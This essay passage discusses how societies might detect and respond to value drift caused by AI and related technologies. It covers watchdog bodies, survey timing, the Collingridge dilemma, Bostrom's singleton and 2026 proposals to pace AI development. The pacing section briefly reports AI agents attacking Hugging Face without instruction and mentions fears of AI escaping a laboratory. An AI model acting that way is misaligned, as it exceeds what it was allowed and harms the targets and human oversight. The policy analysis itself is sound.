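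### Whether such bodies can speak for the future

Nearly all these bodies are advisory, and critics of the Welsh Act say it lacks strong enforcement powers. The Senedd committee wants the next government to consider letting the Commissioner take public bodies to court. But weak powers matter less in a body that detects drift than in a regulator. Whether a change counts as drift depends on a value judgement that no official should make for everybody, so elected politicians can reasonably have the final say. They should not be able to ignore the warning, however, so a public duty to respond matters more than a veto. The Amish can combine detection with enforcement because a district is small and its adult members chose to join. A national government that controlled its citizens' telephones in the same way would be oppressive.

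A second criticism is that nobody knows what future people will value. Mick Antoniw, a former Welsh minister, told the Senedd committee that the term "future generations" might be nebulous, as the Caerphilly Observer reported. The problem is mild where almost any set of values would lead to the same decision. People in 2100 will need clean groundwater whatever they value, so the Hungarian deputy did not have to guess much about their values. The problem is much worse for the M4, because people in 2100 might prefer the wetlands or might wish they had the road.

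A watchdog for value drift can report how life has changed by the standards that earlier people wrote down, ask living people whether they endorse the change, and oppose decisions that would prevent later generations from reversing it. It can do this without claiming to know future values. This role is more modest than that of a guardian for future generations, and evidence can support it.

The third danger is that the watchdog comes to serve present interests. Walker lists, among the main effects of his recommendations, that 27 public bodies support accreditation as employers who pay a "real living wage". This may well be a good policy, and children who grow up in poverty will live with its effects for decades. But many people also want it for themselves now, so an opponent could reasonably ask whether Walker is promoting a present cause in the name of future generations.

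Companies have stronger reasons to capture a watchdog that could slow down their products. In the example of the two towns, the firm that sells AI companions could pay for the research, supply the witnesses and offer the judges jobs afterwards. Choosing judges by lot would make it harder for the firm to pick them in advance, and banning them from working for the firm later would remove one reward. Neither measure would help if the firm held the only good data on how children use their companions. The watchdog would need the power to demand information from private companies, as OTA could from government departments.

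## Whether a warning would come in time to act on

A watchdog can delay a licence or demand a reply only after someone notices a change, and surveys can take a long time to show one. People then have to agree on a response, and the response needs time to work. All of this has to happen before the change becomes irreversible.

### How long detection takes

Suppose researchers survey people every five years to measure how much they value friendship, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average in each survey has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the difference between two surveys has a standard error of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the true change must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.9 points.

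| True decline | Time to fall 5.9 points | First wave likely to show it | Points lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points a year | 12 years | Year 15 | 7.5 |
| 2 points a year | 3 years | Year 5 | 10 |

Researchers would probably detect the faster decline ten years sooner than the slower one, but people would already have lost more by then. They might detect the slower decline early by chance, since the comparison with the first wave has a 22 per cent chance of showing it in year 5 and a 65 per cent chance in year 10.

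Interviewing four times as many people in each survey would halve the standard error. The slow decline would then probably show in year 10, but the fast one would still not show before year 5, because there would be no survey until then. With annual surveys of the original size, researchers could fit a line through the results and expect to detect the slow decline in year 9 and the fast one in year 3. All these figures assume that the question keeps its meaning.

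Now suppose it takes two years to publish the results, three to agree on a response and three for the response to take effect. With five-yearly surveys, the slow decline would continue for 23 years and reach 11.5 points, while the fast one would continue for 13 years and reach 26. If the loss became irreversible at 20 points, the response to the slow decline would come in time. The response to the fast one would come three years too late, or one year too late with annual surveys. In this example, deciding faster would help the society more than measuring more often.

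Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that AI models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A change that fast could start and finish between two rounds of a survey run every five years.

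### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily control a technology in its early stages, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his best-known statement of this argument, which begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

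A town that had just licensed AI companions for children could easily cancel the licence, but it would not yet know how the companions affected children's friendships. After fifteen years, a survey might show that those friendships had declined. By then, cancelling would be harder, because parents might have arranged their working hours around the companions and the local youth club might have closed.

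The dilemma does not make control impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) reviewed about forty years of experience with environmental, health and safety risks and found many successes. For example, governments got car pollution under control by making manufacturers clean up their cars, though only after millions of dirty ones were on the roads. Such late control was possible partly because people understood how pollutants cause harm, even when the technology producing them was new. It also depended on the environment not collapsing suddenly during the delay.

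Parson found that a technology was harder to control when its risks depended on how people responded to it, as with the effect of smartphones on teenagers' social lives, or when it was too varied to define clearly, for which he gave AI as an example. Drift caused by AI would be hard to control for both reasons. People whose values have drifted may also no longer want to reverse the change. Pollution does not have this problem, because people who breathe smog go on disliking it, so demand for clean air tends to grow as the air gets worse.

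Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* explains that he favoured small units over large ones, low fixed costs, and keeping several options available. He thought people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. A school that followed this advice might rent AI tutors for a year and keep its teachers, instead of dismissing them and signing a twenty-year contract.

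He also described a "hedging circle", in which planners expect demand for energy to grow and build more power stations just in case. Consumers then use more energy because it is plentiful, which seems to prove the planners right. The same could happen with values. If a town closes its youth club because it expects children to want AI companions, more children will want them.

Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge did not say how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how people with little power could influence decisions about it. He did recognise that competition makes correction harder, because rivals concentrate on improving the same technology and stop exploring alternatives.

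### Why one society may be unable to act alone

Competition may prevent a society from acting on even a clear warning. In Bostrom's two scenarios, anyone who kept play or consciousness would lose out to competitors, and he considered two remedies for this.

The first option is to stop the more competitive types from arising. Uploads could check every copy against the original, which would prevent random errors. But minds also change as they grow, learn and acquire new abilities, and nobody could predict all the results. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves, and Bostrom saw no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

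The second remedy is to change what competition rewards. A government could ban the outsourcing of mental faculties, but it would lose the work that separate modules do best. Bostrom thought it would be more efficient to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their own faculties, so that people would outsource only where the gain was largest.

He doubted that a free market would protect such minds without help, partly because of free riding. A million people might all want conscious, playful beings to exist in the distant future, but each would know that their own contribution made almost no difference, and so would spend the money on something else.

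Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A country that taxed its most productive activities would fall behind countries that did not, so selection would start again between countries. A singleton would avoid this because it would have no outside competitors.

How soon a country would fall behind its rivals depends on the difference between their growth rates. If it grows by 2 per cent a year and they grow by 3 per cent, its economy will halve in size relative to theirs in about 71 years. If it grows by 3 per cent and they grow by 13 per cent, this will take about seven and a half years. A country acting alone might therefore protect its way of life for several generations in an economy like today's, but not in one where uploads could double their numbers in days.

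The argument also assumes that a country that falls behind eventually loses the power to choose how it lives. That is likely if its rivals can conquer it, buy up its resources or attract its people, but a small country that rivals cannot threaten could stay poor and keep its way of life.

### Three ways to escape competition

Assadi allows for this possibility. He names three conditions, any one of which might let humanity choose its future.

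**World government.** A government with a monopoly on force could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted, but only for as long as it lasted. Even a million years is a small part of the time in which Earth can support life. Human societies have grown larger over history, which suggests that a world government may come, but no state has ever ruled the whole world.

Independent powers might agree to restrain themselves. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced these rules themselves. Countries also agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

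Such agreements are harder to make when the parties hide information or cannot commit to keeping their promises. Countries could deposit money that they would lose if they cheated, and better technology might help them check on one another. But technology can also help them cheat. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that appeared to verify nuclear disarmament honestly but did not. The winning program could wrongly identify an object containing very little fissile material as a warhead, so a country could have kept weapons it claimed to have dismantled.

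If defence is much easier than attack, a community can ignore its competitors. Assadi suggests that hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, once had this sort of protection because farmers lacked the ships to reach them.

Bostrom's singleton covers more than the first condition, since he said it could be a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that included provisions for enforcing itself. The real alternative to a singleton is defensive advantage, because communities would then not need to coordinate at all.

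Assadi calculates a minimum probability of an evolutionary future by multiplying together the probabilities that each condition will be absent, given that the previous ones are absent. He gives no estimates. With invented figures of 70, 60 and 50 per cent, the minimum is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent by changing only the last figure would require being almost 98 per cent sure of a strong defensive advantage in a world without the other two conditions.

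This calculation assumes that competition would certainly decide the future if all three conditions were absent. The result is a minimum because having one of them would not guarantee that people would choose their future. Assadi notes that people would also need to know a great deal about the long-run effects of their decisions. A world government without good indicators could control policy completely and still fail to notice drift.

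### When the remedy locks in a mistake

Assadi shares Bostrom's worry that a world authority could become a permanent tyranny. He cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its rulers would have no outside world to show them a better way of life, and no rivals to punish them if their economy stagnated. They could stay in power simply by avoiding all change.

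If such a state imposed the same rules everywhere, it would also be bad at detecting drift, because researchers would have no communities with different rules to compare.

A well-meaning authority could also lock in a mistake. Assadi suggests that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people) might preserve a civilisation's values indefinitely. Such systems would not die of old age, and engineers could perhaps copy them exactly and reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted.

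A reset would undo good changes along with bad ones. Slaveholders in 1800 could have used a perfect detector to see exactly when people were beginning to change their minds about slavery, and resets to suppress abolition for as long as the system lasted.

Bostrom answered that a singleton need not forbid experiments, since it could step in later if one went badly. This arrangement would be much better than a static society, but the singleton would have to keep its power to intervene, and the people holding that power could have mistaken values, or their values could drift.

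Assadi thinks encouraging coordination between countries may be more promising than seeking a world government. He also doubts that deliberate efforts would achieve much. If competition is strong enough to shape the future against almost everyone's wishes, it may also defeat attempts to restrain it.

### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His main reasons were that AI was beginning to help build its own successors, and that agents from OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. He warned that within six to twelve months more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

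As The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported, his plan had three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise make this difficult.
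3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought that delaying critical capabilities by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He did not ask companies to stop training models.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing while xAI was raising billions to expand.

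Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei had given China some reason for suspicion, since he also wanted to restrict its access to advanced chips and said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

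This is close to the difficulty Bostrom described. Many of the people involved saw a danger in going too fast, but each government also saw a danger in letting the other go faster.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for AI legislation and listed voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei regarded his five central elements as a minimum and opposed any broad ban on further rules. Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He objected that the company encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself while trying to set a good example.

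### Whether pacing would help detect drift

A delay of one or two years would do little by itself to reveal slow value drift. A two-year delay starting at a random time would have a 40 per cent chance of including a wave of a survey held every five years. If values were moving by 0.5 points a year, they would move by 1 point during the delay, less than the standard error of a single wave.

Pacing would also leave existing systems in use, so people could go on asking today's assistants for moral advice. Any drift this caused would continue while companies worked more slowly on the next models. For detecting drift, it matters more when companies release a model than when they develop it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities. Holding them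 back would not address worries about an AI escaping from a laboratory, but it would give researchers time to record what people valued before they used the new systems.

That baseline record is the most useful thing a short delay could provide, because nobody can collect it once a new assistant has spread everywhere. A year's delay would give researchers time to interview a large group of people, measure how they spend their time, and choose some towns to receive the assistant later than others.

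Amodei proposed embedded evaluators to check safety practices, but with the right permission and privacy rules, they could also measure how often people hand moral decisions to an AI, or how much of a company's work goes ahead without human review.

### Temporary and permanent limits

A society that limits a technology only temporarily can act on weaker evidence, because a false alarm does it less harm. In the survey example, researchers could accept a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm in each comparison instead of 5 per cent. They would then need a change of 4.5 points instead of 5.9, and would probably detect the slow decline in year 10 instead of year 15.

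Suppose an alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and real drift would do 30 units of harm. A permanent ban would prevent that harm but lose 10 units of benefits, whether or not the alarm was right. Its expected value is 0.5 × 30 − 10, or 5 units. A five-year limit loses 2 units and stops the drift in the meantime. If people then find out whether the alarm was right, and impose the ban only if it was, the expected value is 0.5 × (30 − 10) − 2, or 8 units.

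The temporary limit is better only because people learn something from it. If they knew no more after five years than at the start, they would face the same choice and have lost 2 units by waiting. Five years may well be too short to detect slow drift. At 0.5 points a year, a place with the limit and a place without it would differ by only 2.5 points, and a survey would have a 22 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The limit should therefore last long enough for researchers to tell whether such drift is happening, or cover enough separate communities for them to tell sooner.

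Scientists have used temporary limits before. In the 1970s they paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, assessed the risks, and resumed with stricter laboratory safety rules. Parson notes that such pauses are easier when a small, closely connected group does the research and public agencies fund much of it. He also accepts that nobody can be sure whether the scientists judged the risks well or were lucky. There are only a few leading AI companies, but they compete for customers and investors, and limiting the use of their systems would affect hundreds of millions of people.

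For risks that people do not yet understand well, Parson recommends early controls that regulators can later tighten or loosen. This suits value drift, but temporary limits are easier to remove than permanent ones. Competitors will press for their removal, and people whose values have already drifted may agree. A limit that needs a new majority every year could lapse just as the evidence against the technology was becoming clear. A fixed term of several years, with the measurements and the date of the next decision agreed in advance, would be harder to abandon early.

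A permanent limit is easier to justify when it prevents a permanent change that almost any set of values would condemn. Replacing all conscious minds with unconscious modules is the clearest case, because nobody would be left to notice the mistake or correct it. Even then, people could begin by banning the replacement of the last conscious minds while they continued to study which modules are conscious, and relax the ban if they turned out to be wrong.
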